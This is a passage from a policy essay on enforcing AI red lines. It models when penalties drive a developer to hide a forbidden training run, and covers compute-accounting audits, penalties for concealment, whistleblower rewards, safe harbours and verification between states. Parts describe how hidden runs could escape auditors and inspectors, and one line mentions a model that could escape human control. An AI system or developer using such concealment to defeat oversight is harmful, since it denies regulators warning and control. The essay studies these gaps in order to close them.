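| 80 | 10% | 20 | 42 | hide |
| 40 | 20% | 60 | 42 | announce |
| 200 | 10% | −100 | 30 | hide |
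| 400 | 10% | −300 | 10 | hide |
| 200 | 20% | −100 | 10 | hide |
| 400 | 20% | −300 | −30 | abstain |

When the penalty is light, doubling it drives a developer who was breaking the rule openly into hiding, while doubling the chance of detection keeps the breach visible. When the penalty is heavy, either change reduces the developer's gain from hiding by the same amount, and neither is enough on its own to stop the breach. But doubling the chance of detection means the authorities find the hidden breach one time in five instead of one in ten.

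Real fines may be far too small compared with what companies could gain from hidden breaches. If a company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, an EU fine of €600 million deters only hidden breaches that would earn it less than €60 million after the cost of hiding. At a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to €300 million.

### The case for driving breaches underground

Even if a penalty makes a developer hide instead of stopping, the hidden breach may do less harm than an open one. A developer in hiding can't openly order huge numbers of chips or advertise for specialists. It has to split the work among a few trusted people, so the project will probably be smaller, slower and more expensive. Secrecy also makes the developer's methods harder for competitors to copy and keeps the public from using the model.

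These handicaps also make penalties more effective. If the hypothetical developer's secret model were only half as useful, V would fall from 60 to 30 and the stopping threshold would fall from 500 to 200.

Secrecy may also protect the rule itself. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing breaches can weaken an international rule in two ways. A government that learns how many others are breaking the rule will expect less disgrace if it does the same. It may also want a new weapon for its own defence if it learns that a rival has one.

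In one model, a state may break a rule, a second state may follow its example, and an enforcer knows what the first has done. The enforcer does best to publicize the breach unless publicity would fail to make the violator back down and would lead the second state to break the rule too.

To test this, Carnegie and Carson examined how the US handled 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons programmes, drawing heavily on declassified documents. The US government concealed what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials doubted that they could reverse the programme and feared that other states would respond with their own. In the summer of 1969, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's programme that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli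 prime minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden.

The documents show why American officials kept quiet, but not whether their silence stopped anyone from building a bomb. Newspaper readers knew of the Israeli arsenal by 1970 anyway. The enforcer in these cases also knew about the breach and could watch it, whereas an AI regulator may not know that a hidden project exists. So the study supports the claim that open defiance can damage a rule, but it doesn't show that regulators can safely go without knowing about breaches.

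The first mechanism seems likely to apply to AI. If a company openly trained a forbidden model and kept it, other companies would conclude that the red line was not serious. The second may apply even more strongly, since developers and governments already watch each other closely for signs of a lead.

### What secrecy costs

A hidden breach gives others no warning. When a developer announces a dangerous model, governments can restrict it, software companies can fix weaknesses it might exploit, and other laboratories can check whether they are close to building the same thing. If the developer hides the model, they may all first learn of it from the damage it does.

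Hiding violations also keeps other developers from learning from what went wrong. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations after incidents such as the Hugging Face attack identified specific changes that would make AI systems safer, though their limited scope left important questions open. A company that hides a forbidden project can't invite outside investigators when something goes wrong. It may also get worse at noticing problems itself. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the governance of Japan's nuclear industry encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while they followed formal procedures.

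Secrecy may not reassure rivals either. In Carnegie and Carson's model, hiding one state's breach restrains a second state only if the second mostly trusts the first. A suspicious state assumes that a breach has probably happened and responds without waiting for proof. If states know that an enforcer sometimes conceals breaches, they may also suspect breaches that never happened. The United States and China don't trust each other much on AI, so a secret American or Chinese project might provoke nearly as strong a response as an open one.

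The hope that hidden projects will stay small may also be too optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions when judging which AI agreements states could check. They assume, for example, that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve. If both assumptions prove right, a project small enough to hide could eventually produce a model as capable as today's largest.

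Whether a hidden breach is better than an open one therefore depends on the red line. For mass surveillance, the harm grows with the number of people watched, and a government that has to hide its system will probably watch fewer. For a model that could escape human control, one copy may be enough to cause the harm, so a secret project with fewer staff and no outside testers could be more dangerous than a public one.

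### Audits that can find a hidden training run

Since violators in hiding won't report themselves, somebody else has to find them. Auditors are one possibility, but most AI audits so far could not have detected a deliberate secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance, according to how much access auditors have and how far they rely on what the company tells them. They estimated in January 2026 when each would be feasible, assuming that significant investment in the top two began soon:

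| Level | Typical length | Can it find a hidden training run? | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | weeks to a few months | no | already |
| Moderate | at least several months | no | early to mid-2026 |
| High | several years | major ones, if computing records are adequate | possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | continuous | even relatively small ones | possibly late 2027 |

At the two lower levels, auditors can catch carelessness, such as a company ignoring its own release procedure or reporting only its best test results. But they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. If those auditors work at these levels, a clean report will be only weak evidence that a company has no forbidden projects.

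Auditors at the higher levels would rely on compute accounting, which means checking whether a company's declared work accounts for all of its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days. If its declared work accounts for 2.7 million, auditors need an explanation for the other 300,000. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have used them for a hidden run. The method therefore depends on accurate records of ordinary idle time, and it can't reveal chips that the company never declared.

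To close such gaps, Brundage and colleagues propose random samples of computer logs, short-notice inspections and rewards for employees who disclose missing computing power. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. A company with something to hide would then gain less by keeping inspectors out.

The estimated cost is modest, at $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. A $5 million annual audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million. Technical feasibility and independence are harder problems. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees have a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the third level and above.

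Auditors can also examine a developer's past conduct if the evidence survives. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever runs it. A long record, like the Biological Passport in sport, lets inspectors find changes they would miss on a single visit. A developer that expects inspectors may avoid creating incriminating records, so the most useful records are ones that computers produce automatically and staff can't alter unnoticed.

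### A separate penalty for concealment

Lawmakers can also punish concealment more heavily than the breach itself. At a penalty of 80 and a 10 percent chance of detection, the hypothetical developer gets 20 by announcing its breach and 42 by hiding it. An added penalty of more than 220 for concealment would make hiding the worse choice. The developer would still break the rule, but the authorities would know about it and could intervene.

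If the basic penalty is 200, an additional penalty for concealment can't make the developer breach openly, because the basic penalty alone exceeds its gain by 100. An additional penalty above 300 would make it abstain instead. So penalizing concealment keeps breaches open only while the basic penalty is lower than the total gain from the breach, and a penalty for crossing a red line is presumably meant to exceed that gain.

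Penalties for concealment also invite better concealment, as Sanchirico warned, and harsher ones did not measurably change how often Italian drivers fled accidents. A penalty for missing records would be easier to enforce. Suppose inspectors notice missing computing records 80 percent of the time, though they rarely discover what the company did. At a basic penalty of 200, hiding is worth 30 to the developer. A penalty of only 40 for missing records would cost it 32 on average, enough to make it abstain. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that a forbidden model existed. But honest companies lose data too, so the law would need to allow for small gaps and require companies to back up the most important records.

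### Employees who know

Even a small secret project needs engineers, and some of them may object. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, drawn at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers.

At least 90 percent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. At least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons, while 27 percent also had a financial motive. Their employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, most often through harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four received death threats. (The ranges reflect cases where the evidence was unclear.) Half first complained inside their own organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it.

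Beri and Baker recommend an office dedicated to AI that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay rewards. They also want the law to ban retaliation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need more because they could be giving up very lucrative careers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At a 20 percent share, a $100 million reward would require a $500 million penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would produce a reward of $200,000.

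Giving employees who report violations a share of the penalty partly offsets the better hiding that harsher penalties cause, because a larger fine also increases the reward for reporting. If lawmakers double the hypothetical developer's penalty from 200 to 400 and the chance of detection stays at 10 percent, the developer continues in secret. If the larger reward raises that chance to 15 percent, the developer's expected payoff from hiding is 50 − 0.15 × 400 = −10, so it stops.

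The 30 cases don't show how often employees speak up, because the sample contains only famous cases in which the tip succeeded. It leaves out everyone who kept quiet or wasn't believed. The low share who sought anonymity, 13 percent, is probably misleading for the same reason. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. If each had independently had just a 1 percent chance of going public, the chance that at least one did would have been 45 percent. But people in the same field share loyalties and fears, so sixty potential whistleblowers may offer little more protection than a few.

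Tips can also come too late. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of all the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. That is quick by ordinary standards, but a training run can finish in months. An understaffed office would add to the delay. The Securities and Exchange Commission received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

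### Leniency for accidents

GovAI recommends trying a safe harbour for candid, early reports, together with mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from what they report. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Because the authorities would already hold the deposit, they could keep it as a penalty without winning a lawsuit, but they would still have to discover that the company was cheating.

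The safe harbours in Brundage and colleagues would instead protect outside researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith, so that companies can't threaten them with legal action for finding a problem. This improves detection without forgiving any violation by the developer.

Leniency for developers works much better for accidents than for deliberate breaches. Suppose the hypothetical developer finds that a model has crossed a red line by accident and is too unreliable to use. The penalty is 200. Covering up the accident would cost 10, plus an expected penalty of 20, for a total of 30. If a safe harbour cancels the penalty and reporting costs 15 in legal fees and bad publicity, the developer is better off reporting.

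If the company trained the model on purpose and wants to keep it, the same offer won't get it to report. Hiding is worth 30 to the company even after the expected penalty, while reporting means losing the model and still paying 15. The government could make reporting attractive only by letting the company keep the model or paying it to confess, and either would defeat the purpose of the red line.

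Leniency announced in advance could encourage deliberate breaches. A developer could train a forbidden model, use it for a year, then report it just before inspectors arrived and keep the gains without penalty. A safe harbour that covers deliberate violators therefore needs to take away those gains, but fewer violators will come forward as it takes away more.

Accidents also teach more for each report, since a failure that surprised one developer may surprise others, while a company that broke a rule on purpose mostly reveals that the rule was worth breaking. (It may still reveal how it evaded the inspectors.)

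A law that offers leniency only for accidents has to define them. The usual definitions of an incident don't help much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates events that caused harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. This distinction doesn't depend on the developer's intent, so either kind of event can result from an engineer's honest mistake or from a forbidden experiment run on purpose.

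A rule could infer intent from documents the company had to file beforehand. Before a large training run, a developer would state what it planned to build, which abilities it expected the model to have and which results would make it stop. A breach would count as accidental if all of these conditions held:

- The company had declared the run, and its forecast was reasonable.
- It stopped using the model when it noticed the breach.
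- It reported the breach within a fixed number of days.
- It kept the records that investigators needed.
- It had not reported the same kind of failure before and then left the cause in place.

If a company continued after its own tests showed that the model had crossed the line, the breach would become deliberate from that day, even if it began innocently. This gives developers another reason to test less thoroughly. The law could require certain tests. It could also start the deadline when the company should have known about the breach, as the immunity rules for American pilots do. Some cases would remain disputed, such as that of a company that didn't exactly intend the breach but trained the model despite expecting a 5 percent chance of crossing the line.

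### When the violator is a state

None of this works the same way against a government. A court can fine a company and seize its computers, but no court can compel a powerful state. Other states can impose sanctions, cut aid or isolate it diplomatically, but they do so only when it suits their wider interests.

The United States has enforced limits on nuclear weapons unevenly. In the mid-1970s it threatened to cut South Korea's $225 million in annual military aid and made loans for its nuclear industry depend on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea, which relied on American protection, suspended its weapons programme in December 1976. Brazil depended less on the United States, and American officials judged that pressure would not change its plans. The United States also helped to hide five nuclear programmes, which shows that an enforcer may prefer not to expose a violator. If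 the United States or China discovered that a friendly government had crossed an AI red line, it might also choose to keep the violation secret.

Carnegie and Carson think an international organisation could be less selective, because many states take part in it. The red lines campaign wants such a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency was weak for decades. Until 1991 its inspectors visited only sites that states had declared, and they never used their power to carry out special inspections of suspicious sites. The agency took nearly four years to learn of South Korea's secret nuclear programme. Governments strengthened its powers after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had progressed.

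An AI inspectorate would need better access from the start, and states would have to agree to it. According to Harack and colleagues, satellites and spies can roughly reveal another country's computing and power infrastructure, but can't reliably reveal what its chips are calculating. They conclude that states could not verify rules for computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Rules for AI-enabled weapons are much harder to verify because weapons move around, the technical means of checking them are limited, and an army won't readily let an adversary examine them. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of these rules, which is discouraging for campaigners who want a red line on autonomous weapons.

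One difficulty with checking data centres is that an inspector who learns whether a state obeyed the rules may also learn its secrets. In Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, the proposed solution works roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the data centre records a cryptographic fingerprint of each computation. The fingerprint identifies the data without revealing any of it.
2. Later, the inspected state brings the data to a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee.
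3. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has substituted something else.
4. They run a test that checks, for example, whether a training run broke the agreed rules, and release only the result.

Parts of this method already exist. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have run tests in which each side kept its data private from the other. But Brundage and colleagues note that the tests involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use, and Harack warns that current technology may not withstand an attack by a country like the United States or China. The method also checks only computers that have the equipment. A state could still train a forbidden model on chips it had not declared, so inspectors would need to know where the world's advanced chips are.

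Governments might accept a weaker agreement sooner. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers one in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. Neither country would have to limit what it built, and only an undeclared or unmonitored run above that size would be a breach.

In the model, an agreement that only requires states to declare their runs removes the main reason to hide them, because declaring a run carries no penalty. A state would hide one only if surprise were worth enough. Suppose surprise is worth 25, hiding subtracts 10, and sanctions subtract another 100 if the other side detects the secret run. At a 10 percent chance of detection, hiding brings 25 − 10 − 10 = 5, so the state hides. At 20 percent it brings −5, and the state does better to declare the run. But such an agreement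 only provides warning, and a state could openly approach a red line while fully complying.

Daley doesn't claim that both governments would sign. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. States that do want an agreement may disagree over inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

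For AI, Daley expects the dispute to be self-reinforcing. Fear of espionage makes a state restrict access, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of espionage grows. Better monitoring technology may not help, since a system that can detect a forbidden run from small clues can also extract military secrets from them. Daley recommends that scientists from both sides begin joint tests before negotiators commit to a position. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

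### Harm that no penalty can undo

Punishment deters a violator only if someone can impose it afterwards. Kierans and colleagues point to the US law on nuclear accidents, which since 1957 has limited the industry's liability to the maximum insurance available. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't reduce the damage a meltdown can cause. A frontier developer's liability is capped in a similar way even without such a law, because it can't pay more than it owns. For a disaster that would cost many times the company's value, the expected penalty is too low, however large the statutory fine.

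If humans permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no functioning court to punish the developer. A developer that considers this possibility will expect no legal penalty in the case where the harm is greatest. It may still hold back, regardless of the red line, because its own staff and owners would suffer too.

Less extreme cases have a similar problem. Once someone has copied a company's forbidden model, destroying the original doesn't remove the copies. A regime that discovers the training run only at that point gives governments information but no warning, as Daley puts it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that can start small, such as additional inspections or a suspension of access to the other country's market.

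For red lines of this kind, penalties are more useful against earlier steps that do no harm themselves, such as starting a large training run without declaring it, switching off monitoring equipment or refusing an inspector. A company that has done one of these things still exists and can still pay a penalty or stop. If inspectors notice within days that a data centre has stopped sending records, they can order the company to stop before the model is finished, even if they never find out what it was trying to build.
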